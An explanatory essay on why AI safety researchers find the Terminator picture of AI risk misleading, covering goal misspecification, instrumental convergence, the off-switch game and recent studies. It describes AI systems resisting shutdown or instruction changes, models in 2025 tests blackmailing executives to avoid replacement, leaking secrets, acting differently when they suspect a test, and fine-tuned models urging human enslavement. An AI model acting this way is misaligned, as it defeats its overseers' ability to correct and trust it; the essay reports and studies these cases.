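# Why AI safety researchers call the Terminator picture of AI risk misleading

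## The films, the headlines and the complaint

The Terminator framing presents the risk from artificial intelligence (AI) as conscious, hostile machines attacking people with armed robots. It takes its name from a series of science fiction films that began in 1984. Some of the people most worried about advanced AI object to it, including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook; Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist who has written about the dangers of AI since the 2000s; Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who spent much of his career at Oxford; and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank founded in 2014. They think the danger lies in very capable systems that pursue the wrong goals, and that images of armed robots distract from this.

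An everyday case shows what they mean by a wrong goal. Suppose a company puts an AI system in charge of customer service and instructs it to bring down the number of open complaints. The system finds that the quickest way is to close complaints without solving them. The company wanted satisfied customers but asked for a low number, so it gave the system a misspecified goal: an objective, or a reward in training, that leaves out or distorts part of what people want. The result is misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues goals that differ from what its makers or users want. (A misspecified goal is only one route to misalignment, since training can also leave a system with aims that nobody wrote down.)

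With a weak system, the company notices within a week or so and corrects the instruction. A superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks, might pursue the same goal by making complaining so difficult that customers give up. It might also stop the manager from changing the instruction, because the change would leave more complaints open.

### The two films

James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984) is mostly a chase. Arnold Schwarzenegger plays an android assassin, living tissue over a metal skeleton, that arrives in Los Angeles from the year 2029 to kill a waitress named Sarah Connor, whose unborn son John will lead the human resistance against the machines. A resistance soldier, Kyle Reese, follows the assassin back in time to protect her, and she eventually crushes it in a hydraulic press. In *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), a more advanced, shape-shifting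 assassin comes for John as a boy, and the resistance sends a reprogrammed android of the old type to guard him. Both chases stem from a nuclear war that Skynet, a military AI system, starts in order to wipe out humanity, for reasons that the two films explain slightly differently. The second film dates the attack to 29 August 1997. Because the films are set in 1984 and 1995, the attack drives the plot but stays outside the main action, and the audience learns about it mainly from dialogue.

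Most viewers remember the android. In Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies* (2022), the journalist Matthew Yglesias observes that people who saw the films once, twenty years ago, think of them as films about Schwarzenegger getting into fights, and that fights do take up most of the screen time. The story also began with the android's body. Cameron, ill with a fever in Rome, dreamed of a metal torso dragging itself out of an explosion holding kitchen knives, and set out to write something like a slasher film around it. Near the end of the film, a burning tank truck strips the android down to its metal skeleton. Many people came to know that skeleton, as the film earned about $78 million on a $6.4 million budget, and the sequel earned more than $500 million and was the highest-grossing film of 1991.

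### Armed robots in the news

The films' metal skeleton was the obvious picture for an editor with a story about AI and human extinction, because it is easier to photograph than a defence network that launches missiles.

The headline that FLI likes to mock traces back to a newspaper article with no robots in it. The article, *Stephen Hawking* (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014), ran in the British newspaper The Independent on 1 May 2014. The physicist Stephen Hawking and Russell wrote it with Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, two physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They used the release of the Johnny Depp film *Transcendence* to argue that hardly anyone was doing serious research on the risks of AI. They mentioned weapons that choose their own targets as a near-term problem. Further ahead, they imagined AI that outwits financial markets, manipulates human leaders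 and develops weapons that people cannot understand. They wrote that the effect of AI depends in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on whether anyone can control it at all.

*Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017) gives the Daily Mail's headline as "Stephen Hawking Warns That Rise of Robots May Be Disastrous for Mankind." The book's endnote dates the Mail article to 2 May 2014, one day after the piece in The Independent, but gives a different title, about AI as possibly the worst thing to happen to humanity. The two phrases were probably halves of one long headline. The second closely resembles the last paragraph of the Independent piece, so Tegmark was very likely complaining about a report on an article he had helped to write.

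Tegmark also co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), and the same passage appears with small changes on its web page *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*. FLI complains that such articles typically come with "an evil-looking robot carrying a weapon", and that some journalists seem fixated on metal monsters with shiny red eyes. It jokes that the articles are rather impressive, because they sum up so neatly the scenario that AI researchers don't worry about. FLI says this scenario combines as many as three mistakes: that the danger depends on machines becoming conscious, that it depends on their turning evil, and that it comes from robots.

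In January 2015, FLI held a three-day conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico and kept journalists out. Tegmark attributes this to the coverage of a recent event at MIT, where the entrepreneur Elon Musk had talked about space exploration for an hour and most media reported only his answer to one stray question about AI, "we are summoning the demon". After the conference, FLI published an open letter that called for research on making AI robust and beneficial. According to Tegmark, the most alarming word in it was "pitfalls". Media nevertheless illustrated the story with murderous terminators, and one outlet reported in its headline that Musk and Hawking had signed "in Hopes of Preventing Robot Uprising". Volunteers who checked the signatures had to remove "Skynet" and "Sarah Jeanette Connor", both names from the Terminator films.

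Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) attacked CNET and BBC News for putting frightening headlines on stories that quoted nobody who had worked on FLI's letter. Viktoriya Krakovna, another of FLI's founders, told the magazine that FLI had wanted to present AI researchers as responsible, and was alarmed at how the press had read the letter.

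Popular Science and FLI disliked the same headlines for nearly opposite reasons. The magazine thought they made a remote worry look urgent, while FLI thought they made a serious worry look silly. Popular Science called the fear of superintelligence overblown and said that only an extreme minority of researchers felt it. Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell who had contributed to the letter, told the magazine that an AI takeover was "not that big of a worry for us". After Musk announced $10 million in research funding that FLI would distribute, the magazine added a note conceding that it had underplayed FLI's interest in superintelligence.

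News outlets kept presenting AI risk as a threat from robots after researchers complained. In October 2016 Hawking spoke at the launch of a new AI research centre in Cambridge. The dangers he listed, according to the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*, included "new ways for the few to oppress the many". The Russian broadcaster RT's *Robots could be the worst thing ever for humanity, warns Stephen Hawking* left out "the few" and had robots developing autonomous weapons or new methods to "oppress the many". Hawking had warned about what some people might do to others with AI, but RT presented this as a warning about machines. Even an interview with Tegmark ran in Scientific American as *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, under a picture of a robot arm.

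These examples come from the memories of people who were irritated by them, so they don't show how common the pictures were. Tegmark also saw many sober articles about the open letter. He recalls the announcement of FLI's first research grants as the first time coverage of its work was fairly nuanced and free of killer robots.

### Who objected, and when

The complaint is older than these headlines. *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2006), a chapter published in the 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, opens by warning that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. Yudkowsky, who worked at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), gives "marching robot armies" as an example of the wrong kind of forecast, along with a hopeful one, a cure for cancer. Both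 forecasts treat "AIs" as one kind of thing with one set of wishes, when possible minds could differ from each other far more than human minds do. Yudkowsky thought the job was to choose and build one particular system whose good effects people could vouch for.

At that time few people outside a small circle were listening. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* places the field's move into the mainstream between 2013 and 2022, and in those years the objectors had to answer questions about the films. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. In an interview that September, *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* (Bostrom, 2014), Bostrom was asked whether it would all be like *Terminator*. Bostrom answered that novels and films suffer from a "good-story bias". They can explore only scenarios that entertain, which usually means humanlike heroes, a struggle long enough for plot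 complications, and perhaps an invincible machine with one fatal flaw. Nobody would film a story in which nothing unusual happens until everyone is suddenly dead. Yet Bostrom considered such an ending much more probable than one in which a band of "square-jawed men" holds out against armed robots. Asked next whether people should stop building robots, Bostrom replied that the danger lay in a future machine's mind and had nothing in particular to do with its body.

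Russell took up the theme in the same year, in the article with Hawking and in a short essay called *Of Myths and Moonshine*. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) later published a reply to a list of claims by Yudkowsky, one of which was that "an AI doesn't need to specifically hate you to hurt you". Russell returned to the theme at book length in *Human Compatible* (2019), where he blamed the practice of building machines to pursue fixed objectives that people cannot state correctly.

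FLI's myths page is harder to place in this sequence because it has no date. Its passage on risk matches Tegmark's 2017 book almost word for word. Its reading list includes a podcast from 2018, so FLI was evidently still editing the page in 2018 or later.

The best-known version of the complaint comes from that podcast, the *AI* episode of the writer Sam Harris's series *Waking Up*. Harris dismissed armies of spontaneously malicious robots as a cartoon fear that nobody serious holds. Yudkowsky agreed and added that everyone in the debate, whatever their view of the risk, was by now annoyed at seeing "a picture of the Terminator" attached to each new article about it. The pseudonymous writer skluug quotes this exchange in a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, alongside a remark the journalist Kelsey Piper made in March 2021 on a podcast with Yglesias. Yglesias had just played a clip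 from *Terminator 2* and asked whether the threat was real. Piper replied that AI risk did not look much like *Terminator* and that such stories had "sort of damaged" work on the problem. She said that people who picture robots with guns and a deep loathing for humanity will naturally call the whole idea ridiculous.

In the reply, Piper accuses the films of getting the danger wrong and of making it sound absurd. The second charge is about audiences rather than AI, so it needs a different kind of evidence, and it could be true even if the films were accurate. Yglesias and skluug, who both take AI risk seriously, disputed the first charge in 2022. They thought the problem was the android, and that Skynet was a decent place to start.

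## Why a capable machine with the wrong goal needs no hatred

Researchers say the films get the danger wrong in the three ways listed on FLI's myths page. They argue that a machine with no feelings, no malice and no body could still do enormous harm if it were very good at reaching its goal and the goal was wrong.

### Consciousness

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) argues that a superintelligence's actions matter whether or not it experiences anything. A driverless car that runs you over harms you just as much if it feels nothing. FLI also rejects the common objection that a machine without a mind cannot want anything and so cannot be after anybody. A machine can have a goal in the sense that its behavior follows a pattern, even if it has no sense of purpose. For example, the simplest explanation of a heat-seeking missile's path is that its goal is to hit the target, and the missile is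 dangerous to the people it is chasing whether or not it has a mind.

In *Human Compatible* (Penguin, 2019), Russell writes that "it's competence, not consciousness, that matters", which he thinks Hollywood misses. He asks the reader to imagine analysing some code and finding that the program, once running, will form and carry out a plan that ends in the destruction of the human race, much as a chess program carries out a plan that ends in its opponent's defeat. The reader then learns that the running program will also be conscious. Russell says the prediction should stay the same, because it came from the code and the code hasn't changed.

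Nobody can do such an analysis on a large AI model today. Its behaviour comes from training rather than from instructions that a person wrote, and researchers still struggle to interpret the result. But Russell's claim is about what fixes a machine's behaviour, and it holds even where people cannot work the behaviour out in advance. (Consciousness could still matter a great deal for how people ought to treat a machine.)

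### Hatred

In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that thinks a million times faster than people and works out how proteins fold. It orders custom-made proteins from laboratories and uses them to build tiny machines that can assemble things atom by atom. This takes about a week. The AI could then rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal, and would not need robot armies or blackmail. In a much-quoted sentence, Yudkowsky writes that the AI feels neither hatred nor love for anyone, but that "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

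Yudkowsky means the atoms literally, but admits that the scenario is only something he thought up. A reader can doubt the nanotechnology and still accept the underlying argument, which appears without the week-long timetable in a later list of claims that Caplan answered. Yudkowsky argued there that a machine with other uses for matter would have to forgo some of them to leave people alive. People take up land, energy and materials, and for a machine whose goal gives no weight to people, all of that would be waste. Caplan, who was sceptical of the overall case, agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

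In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) turned this into a general argument with two claims. The first, the orthogonality thesis, holds that an agent of almost any intelligence, high or low, could have almost any final goal, meaning a goal that it pursues for its own sake. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could be very skilled at all three and have counting the grains of sand on one island as its only final goal. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), Russell gives the more everyday example that making a self-driving car a better driver won't make it start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17.

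The thesis is about what is possible. Bostrom allows for exceptions, such as a system too simple to hold a complicated goal, and he does not claim that engineers could easily give a superintelligence any goal they chose. If he is right, though, nobody can assume that a machine will become kinder as it becomes more intelligent.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks objects that no program could be smart enough to subvert human society in pursuit of a goal without understanding the trouble it was causing. Russell replies that the program might understand perfectly well. If its goal leaves out the things people care about, it has no reason to treat the trouble as a problem.

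Bostrom's other claim, instrumental convergence, is that very different final goals call for many of the same means. He lists staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and gaining resources. The customer-service system that stops its manager from changing its instructions is protecting its present goal. A machine built to calculate the digits of pi would have no grudge against people, and might cooperate with them for years because they supply its electricity. But if its situation changed and it came to expect more digits from a world without people, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn", Bostrom writes, even though its goal would be the same.

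Bostrom also names conditions that weaken the argument. An agent may not find it worthwhile to gather resources if it lacks the technology to do so easily, or if its rivals are as powerful as it is. The pi machine would therefore act against people only if it were strong enough to gain by doing so.

### Robots

A machine could do most of what Bostrom lists without a body. FLI says that a misaligned superintelligence would need only an internet connection. Once rich, it could pay people to do physical work, or manipulate them into it, without their knowing what the work was for, even if nobody could ever build a robot. FLI compares this to the way people control tigers by being smarter, not stronger.

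Software without a body already influences people on a large scale. In *Human Compatible*, Russell gives the example of the algorithms that choose what social media users see, which companies typically design to maximise clicks. An algorithm can get more clicks by learning what a user likes. Russell argues that it can also get them by changing the user, because people with more extreme political views click more predictably. He also blames such algorithms for a resurgence of fascism, a far bigger claim than the example needs.

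Russell also campaigns against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, and he initiated *Slaughterbots*, a widely viewed 2017 video about them. The danger from these weapons comes from what people would do with them. A treaty banning them all would not reduce the danger from a superintelligence with the wrong goal.

### The coffee robot and its off switch

Many people first respond that someone can always switch the machine off. Alan Turing, the British computing pioneer, raised this idea in a 1951 radio talk but didn't put much faith in it. Russell responds to it in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016) with the example of a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee.

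Suppose a delivered coffee is worth 1 to the robot and a failed errand is worth 0. While the off switch works, somebody may press it along the way, so the robot's chance of success is 0.90. If the robot disables the switch first, its chance rises to 0.99, with spills and other accidents accounting for the remaining 0.01. Disabling the switch has the higher expected value, 0.99 rather than 0.90, so the robot does it. Its goal doesn't include survival, and the switch matters only because it makes coffee less likely. The robot would make the same choice if the gap were much smaller, because nothing in its goal favors leaving the switch working.

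Russell traces this behaviour to what he calls the "standard model" of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. In *Human Compatible*, he credits the warning to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1960 that people who use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with had better be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire".

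Because the danger comes from the machine's objective, Russell wants to change the objective itself, by building machines that aim at what people want and are unsure what that is. Leaving out hostile emotions would not solve the problem, since the coffee robot has none. Keeping AI inside computers instead of robots would not solve it either, since a program can interfere with its off switch just as well.

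*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, explains why this should help. The robot in the paper wants to do whatever is best for a particular person. It can carry out its plan without waiting for approval, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch. Suppose, again only for illustration, that the robot thinks its plan has a 0.8 chance of being worth +1 to the person and a 0.2 chance of being worth −2.

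| What the robot does | Plan is good (chance 0.8) | Plan is bad (chance 0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts regardless | +1 | −2 | 0.4 |
| Waits for a well-informed person | +1 | 0 (person vetoes it) | 0.8 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Acting regardless yields 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. Waiting yields 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, because the person stops the plan in exactly the cases where it would do damage. The robot therefore keeps its off switch because doing so serves its goal.

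Other numbers would give the same result. Acting regardless yields the average of the plan's possible values to the person. Waiting replaces every negative value with zero, so its average can never be lower. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is strictly better than both alternatives whenever the robot assigns some probability to the plan being good and some to its being bad.

The proof assumes that the person judges correctly. Suppose instead that the person makes the wrong call with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting then yields 0.8 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 2 × e, or 0.8 − 1.2e. If the robot thinks e is more than one third, this is less than the 0.4 it expects from bypassing the switch, so it would do better to bypass it. A robot that was certain that its plan was good would bypass the switch if it saw any chance of a mistaken veto.

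People would sometimes want a machine to prevent someone from switching it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not show the toddler a big red off switch. But a superintelligence might come to treat every adult like the toddler, because it would keep learning what people want while they got no better at checking its plans.

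*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reworks the problem so that the robot estimates a person's preferences from what they communicate. The robot again never disables the switch if the person is fully rational, but if the person reasons imperfectly, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about their preferences.

A robot that is less sure of what its owner wants than its evidence warrants is also less useful, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss is larger when the robot has more actions to choose from. In their model, the robot can learn what the person wants only by watching whether the person switches it off. If it had another way to learn this, it might disable the switch and find out what the person wants before deciding whether to go ahead.

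### Machines without a survival instinct

Some scientists reject the safety researchers' warning as well as the Terminator picture. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer then at Facebook, argue that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. The two go together in humans because our ancestors were violent primates who used intelligence to gain status and mates. Orangutans are also highly intelligent, but they live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. AI did not evolve by natural selection, so it has no survival instinct unless somebody builds one in. Zador and LeCun expect AI to be used in weapons and to take people's jobs, and they worry more about both than about an unintended takeover. The psychologist Steven Pinker similarly argues that stories of AI takeover project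 "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

Zador and LeCun agree with more of Bostrom's argument than their conclusion suggests. They write that intelligence supplies the means to a goal but not the goal itself, which is close to the orthogonality thesis. They disagree with him about instrumental convergence because they treat the desire for power as a drive that has to be built into a machine. Russell replies that no such drive is needed, since the coffee robot disables its off switch without having a survival instinct.

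*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the thread under LeCun's Facebook post about the article, where the two sides argued over this. LeCun said he understood the coffee argument but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world where people were smart enough to build superintelligent machines and stupid enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He wrote that cars without brakes would kill people, but nobody leaves out the brakes. He also pointed out that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee.

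Bostrom had already considered limited goals of this kind. Even a machine whose goal was to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep gathering resources to recheck its count, if doing so didn't sacrifice anything it cared about.

In the coffee example, a penalty of 0.10 for tampering with its switch is just enough to make the robot leave the switch alone. Disabling the switch then yields 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89, slightly less than the 0.90 for leaving it alone. But the robot could get much the same benefit by locking the kitchen door behind it, which the penalty doesn't cover. The penalty would also be far too small if the coffee were worth 10 instead of 1, because tampering would then gain the robot 0.9. Richard Mallah, who also took part in the thread, said that there are too many such caveats to write each of them into an objective, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before it is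 safe enough.

Zador objected that killing people would rarely be the robot's best plan, because people would retaliate. He suggested that an all-powerful robot could instead put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he is trying to prevent. He seems clearly right about this, since people would still lose control under Zador's peaceful alternative.

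They also interpreted Facebook's history differently. LeCun said that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and he considered this a normal case of people noticing a bad objective and fixing it. To Russell, the company had put the wrong objective into a system with billions of users. Both descriptions fit the history, but they disagreed about whether people will always have time to fix a bad objective. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, worried in the thread that more powerful systems would do more damage before anyone could react. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be content with a 99.9% probability of solving the problem, while Russell was not.

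According to The Decoder's *'Apex species'*, LeCun still argues that the debate about existential risk wrongly equates intelligence with dominance. In a talk summarised in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he predicted that future systems would have guardrails built into their objectives, and compared the engineering task to making aircraft safe.

Russell's reply to Zador and LeCun is sound for the robot he describes, but that robot has only one goal and will do anything for a slightly better chance of achieving it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that something can be useful for an agent's goals without the agent being willing to do anything to get it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The usefulness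 of power is therefore not enough to show that a machine would cause a catastrophe. Someone also has to show that it would pursue power even if humanity permanently lost control as a result. Thorstad examines the leading arguments for this, including a mathematical theorem, and thinks none succeeds.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. He assumes, as Russell does, an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected value, and asks what people could predict about it without knowing its final goals. He finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that it would seek power. But the claim often predicts little, because people can't always tell which option gives an agent more power unless they know what it wants. For example, a newspaper is more useful than a shipyard to an agent that wants to change minds, but less useful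 to one that wants to move cargo. The prediction is firmer for an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, so it is most useful for the superintelligence that Russell and Bostrom have in mind.

Thorstad also doubts that a superintelligence would have such a crude goal. In another of Russell's examples, a machine with the goal of curing cancer as fast as possible gives every living person tumours to speed up its trials. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was far from the best available, and it refused, saying that its goal would be to save lives and not to cause needless harm. This is evidence that people can now tell a machine what they want without listing every exception. But Russell's answer to Brooks applies here too, because a model can know what people would object to without giving it any weight. A chat reply mainly tests what the model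 knows, so to learn what it gives weight to, researchers have to watch what it does when its goal conflicts with what people want.

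## Whether Skynet is a fair picture after all

According to skluug, people who reject the Terminator comparison because real machines would not hate anyone have misremembered the films. In the first, Kyle Reese tells Sarah Connor that the defence computers "saw all people as a threat, not just the ones on the other side", and chose extermination in a microsecond. In the second, the reprogrammed android explains that after computers fly American stealth bombers with a perfect record, the government puts Skynet in charge of strategic defence, with no human decisions involved. Skynet learns very fast and becomes self-aware 25 days after going online. Its operators panic and try to shut it down, and Skynet fights back.

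Skynet shows no hatred in either speech. It attacks people because they could stop it, which skluug identifies as instrumental convergence. Schwarzenegger's emotionless assassin fits this reading. skluug suspects that critics are thinking of *The Matrix*, in which a machine compares humanity to a plague.

Yglesias, in Slow Boring, noticed that Skynet's reason for attacking differs between the two speeches. In the first film, it concludes on its own that everyone is a threat. In the second, people really are a threat because they are about to switch it off, and it acts to stop them, like Russell's coffee robot. It also fires at Russia, by then a friendly country, as a means to an end, because the Russian counterattack will destroy its enemies at home.

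skluug and Yglesias are right about the motive, but the speeches leave out the goal, which Russell cares about most. Yglesias supposes that Skynet had some instruction to eliminate threats and applied it to everybody, which would be a good example of a misspecified goal. Reese doesn't mention an instruction, though, and the android doesn't explain what Skynet wants to stay switched on for. A viewer could easily conclude that it just wants to live.

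Yglesias also thinks the films are realistic about politics. Sarah Connor tries to prevent the war by destroying the research behind Skynet, but the third film shows that she only delayed it. Yglesias argues that American, Russian and Chinese forces would each keep building such systems for fear of the others, so somebody has to work out how to build a safe one.

### An awakening, a fair fight and a single machine

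The line about self-awareness sounds like the mistake about consciousness on FLI's list, but self-awareness matters less to the plot than it seems to. It frightens the operators, and Skynet attacks because they then try to switch it off. To defend itself, Skynet would have to know that it was a system people could switch off, but it could know this without feeling anything. The suddenness of the change is harder to defend, since neither Bostrom's nor Russell's argument requires a machine to change at a particular minute.

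The war is a bigger distortion. In *Not Built to Think About AI*, a chapter of *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, Luke Muehlhauser recalls a 2011 radio interview in which the programmer Keefe Roedersheimer said a real superintelligence would be much worse than *Terminator*. When the interviewer asked what could be worse than people hiding in ruins while lasers shoot at them, Roedersheimer answered, "All the people are dead."

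Muehlhauser explains that a machine expecting resistance would try to end it quickly and everywhere at once, without exposing a weakness for heroes to find. As illustrations, he suggests that it might design a contagious virus, or hide underground and use a few thousand existing nuclear weapons. The second is nearly what Skynet does. The films are unrealistic mainly afterward, when Skynet leaves survivors and sends humanoid robots to hunt them.

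skluug accepts that the films hardly attempt to portray superintelligence, but replies that the honest description would then be "worse than Terminator" rather than unlike it. That is fair as far as it goes. Muehlhauser's further worry is that people who know the films are wrong will still start from them and adjust too little. They may go on expecting a fight that humans can win at the last minute.

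Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a disaster in which society comes to rely on many AI systems that seek influence, and breaks down when they fail. A Vox article presented this as an alternative to *Terminator* and took "influence" to mean persuasion. skluug quotes a correction in which Christiano gave control of the military as a central example of influence and conceded that this scenario "really is more like Terminator". The ending resembles that of the films, but no single system starts the disaster, so people couldn't stop it by shutting down one machine.

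### Pulling the plug on a real model

Yglesias and skluug wrote in 2022, when the argument was still mostly about hypothetical machines. Researchers have since put language models into situations much like the one in the second film. A model that behaved like Skynet might feel hatred, might be acting out a hostile character it had learned from human writing, or might be doing harm because harm served some other goal. Bostrom and Russell warn about the last of these.

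The closest test is *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), in which the AI company Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers control of a fictional firm's email. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair. In some versions, they also showed that this executive was about to replace the model with a newer system. In some versions, the model's instructions gave it a goal, such as serving American interests, that clashed with the firm's new direction. The table shows how often four of the models attempted blackmail.

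| Model | Clashing goal and replacement | Replacement only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | about 0% | 0% |

No model attempted blackmail when it had nothing to gain, even though it had the same compromising emails. This is evidence against the models having a general wish to hurt people. In a separate scenario, all 16 models leaked secret documents at least occasionally when leaking served their goal, even though the firm had guaranteed to keep them running.

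The results are more puzzling when the models faced only replacement. The new system had exactly the same goals and would do the job better, so a machine that cared only about the job should have welcomed it. GPT-4.1 stopped blackmailing, as Russell's argument predicts, but Claude Opus 4 mostly continued. Some models wrote that they didn't trust the assurance about the new system, and others wrote that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic could not tell how much of the behaviour came from a desire to survive, bad reasoning or suspicion of the set-up.

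The researchers designed the scenarios to make blackmail look like the only way out, and kept adjusting them until Claude models misbehaved. They knew of no model misbehaving this way in real use. A model might also behave differently if it suspects a test. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether it was being tested, it attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was a test.

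### Models that act the villain

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model, training it further on a small, chosen set of examples of computer code with security holes. The model then began to recommend enslaving humans and to give malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) recount its discovery in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*.

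Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on the same code presented as material for a security course, and most of the effect disappeared, so the harmful code was not enough by itself. The effect seems to depend on the kind of character who would give somebody such code without a warning.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the broad misalignment that follows harmful fine-tuning to a pattern of internal activity that was present before any fine-tuning. Blocking this pattern during fine-tuning reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to a model that had received no harmful training produced misalignment at rates of up to 45.4%.

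Vetter and colleagues tried to find where similar patterns in four smaller models came from. The models' training data is undisclosed, so they used a million web documents as a stand-in and looked for the ones that activated the patterns most strongly. Many of these featured fictional villains, manipulation or domination, and some came from fan pages about fictional characters. The villains were of all kinds, so the finding doesn't point to Skynet, or even to robots, in particular.

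Fine-tuning models on these human-written documents did not reliably make them misaligned. Fewer than 5% of answers were misaligned, and many were incoherent. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that another AI had written from the same material raised the rate to about 10%. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a character the model already knew to the assistant, rather than teach the model a new one.

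Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, apply the same idea to ordinary assistants. They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters from its initial training text, and that later training picks out and refines one of them, the assistant. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on an "Evil" character in one subject also gave harmful advice in others, such as health and car maintenance. The evil trait came through more weakly than flattery or a habit of making things up.

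A misspecified reward can apparently start the same process. Vetter and colleagues cite experiments from 2025 in which training with such a reward led to emergent misalignment without any fine-tuning on harmful examples. In that case, the developers would make the mistake Russell describes, and the model would pick up a hostile character as a result.

### Whether stories about bad AI make models worse

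In May 2026 Anthropic wrote on X that it believed the original source of the blackmail was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (Euronews, 2026). The Next Web (2026) named Reddit threads about Skynet among the texts responsible.

The research behind the announcement, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), is more cautious. It says that Claude "most likely" learned what to expect of AI from science fiction. Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat. The researchers think that when the model had to act on its own in an office, it treated the situation as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had read. This explanation fits one of their tests, in which the model behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

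Kutasov and colleagues then trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about AI behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. With this and other changes to training, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the same kind of test. This is good evidence that stories can improve a model, but weaker evidence that stories had caused the blackmail, because the training might work whatever the cause was.

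A better test is to train otherwise identical models on different amounts of text about bad AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did this with four versions of a small language model, then gave each version thousands of scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one scenario, an AI has to choose whether to make its successor loyal to its developers' goals or to its own. The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned option.

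| Text about AI in the training data | Scenarios the added text covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI clearly helped, but the filter removed neutral discussion as well as portrayals of AI villains, so the improvement may not be due entirely to removing the villains. Adding text about bad AI had a small effect, and only in the scenarios that the text covered. Even there, the model scored about what it would have by choosing at random. Adding text about good AI had a much larger effect. After all four versions received the same further training in safety and helpfulness, the version trained on extra examples of bad AI chose the misaligned option less often than the one trained on ordinary web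 text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has seen many examples of it.

These models were far smaller than commercial ones, and choosing between two written options is very different from running an office. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's 2025 models. The researchers used the same documents about good and bad AI, then trained the model in reasoning. On the multiple-choice scenarios, they found the same ranking with smaller gaps. In more realistic conversations and tasks, they found no consistent difference between the effects of the two kinds of text. The model trained on documents about bad AI did at least as well in every conversation test as one trained on neither kind.

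Blackmail was one of the few tests in which OpenAI found that good examples worked better than bad ones, which agrees with Anthropic's result. Kutasov and colleagues also found that their improvements survived further training. But the two companies used different texts. Anthropic's documents described the particular character it wanted and that character's reasons, while OpenAI reused scenarios about AI systems in general. Kutasov and colleagues admit they don't know which features of their stories matter.

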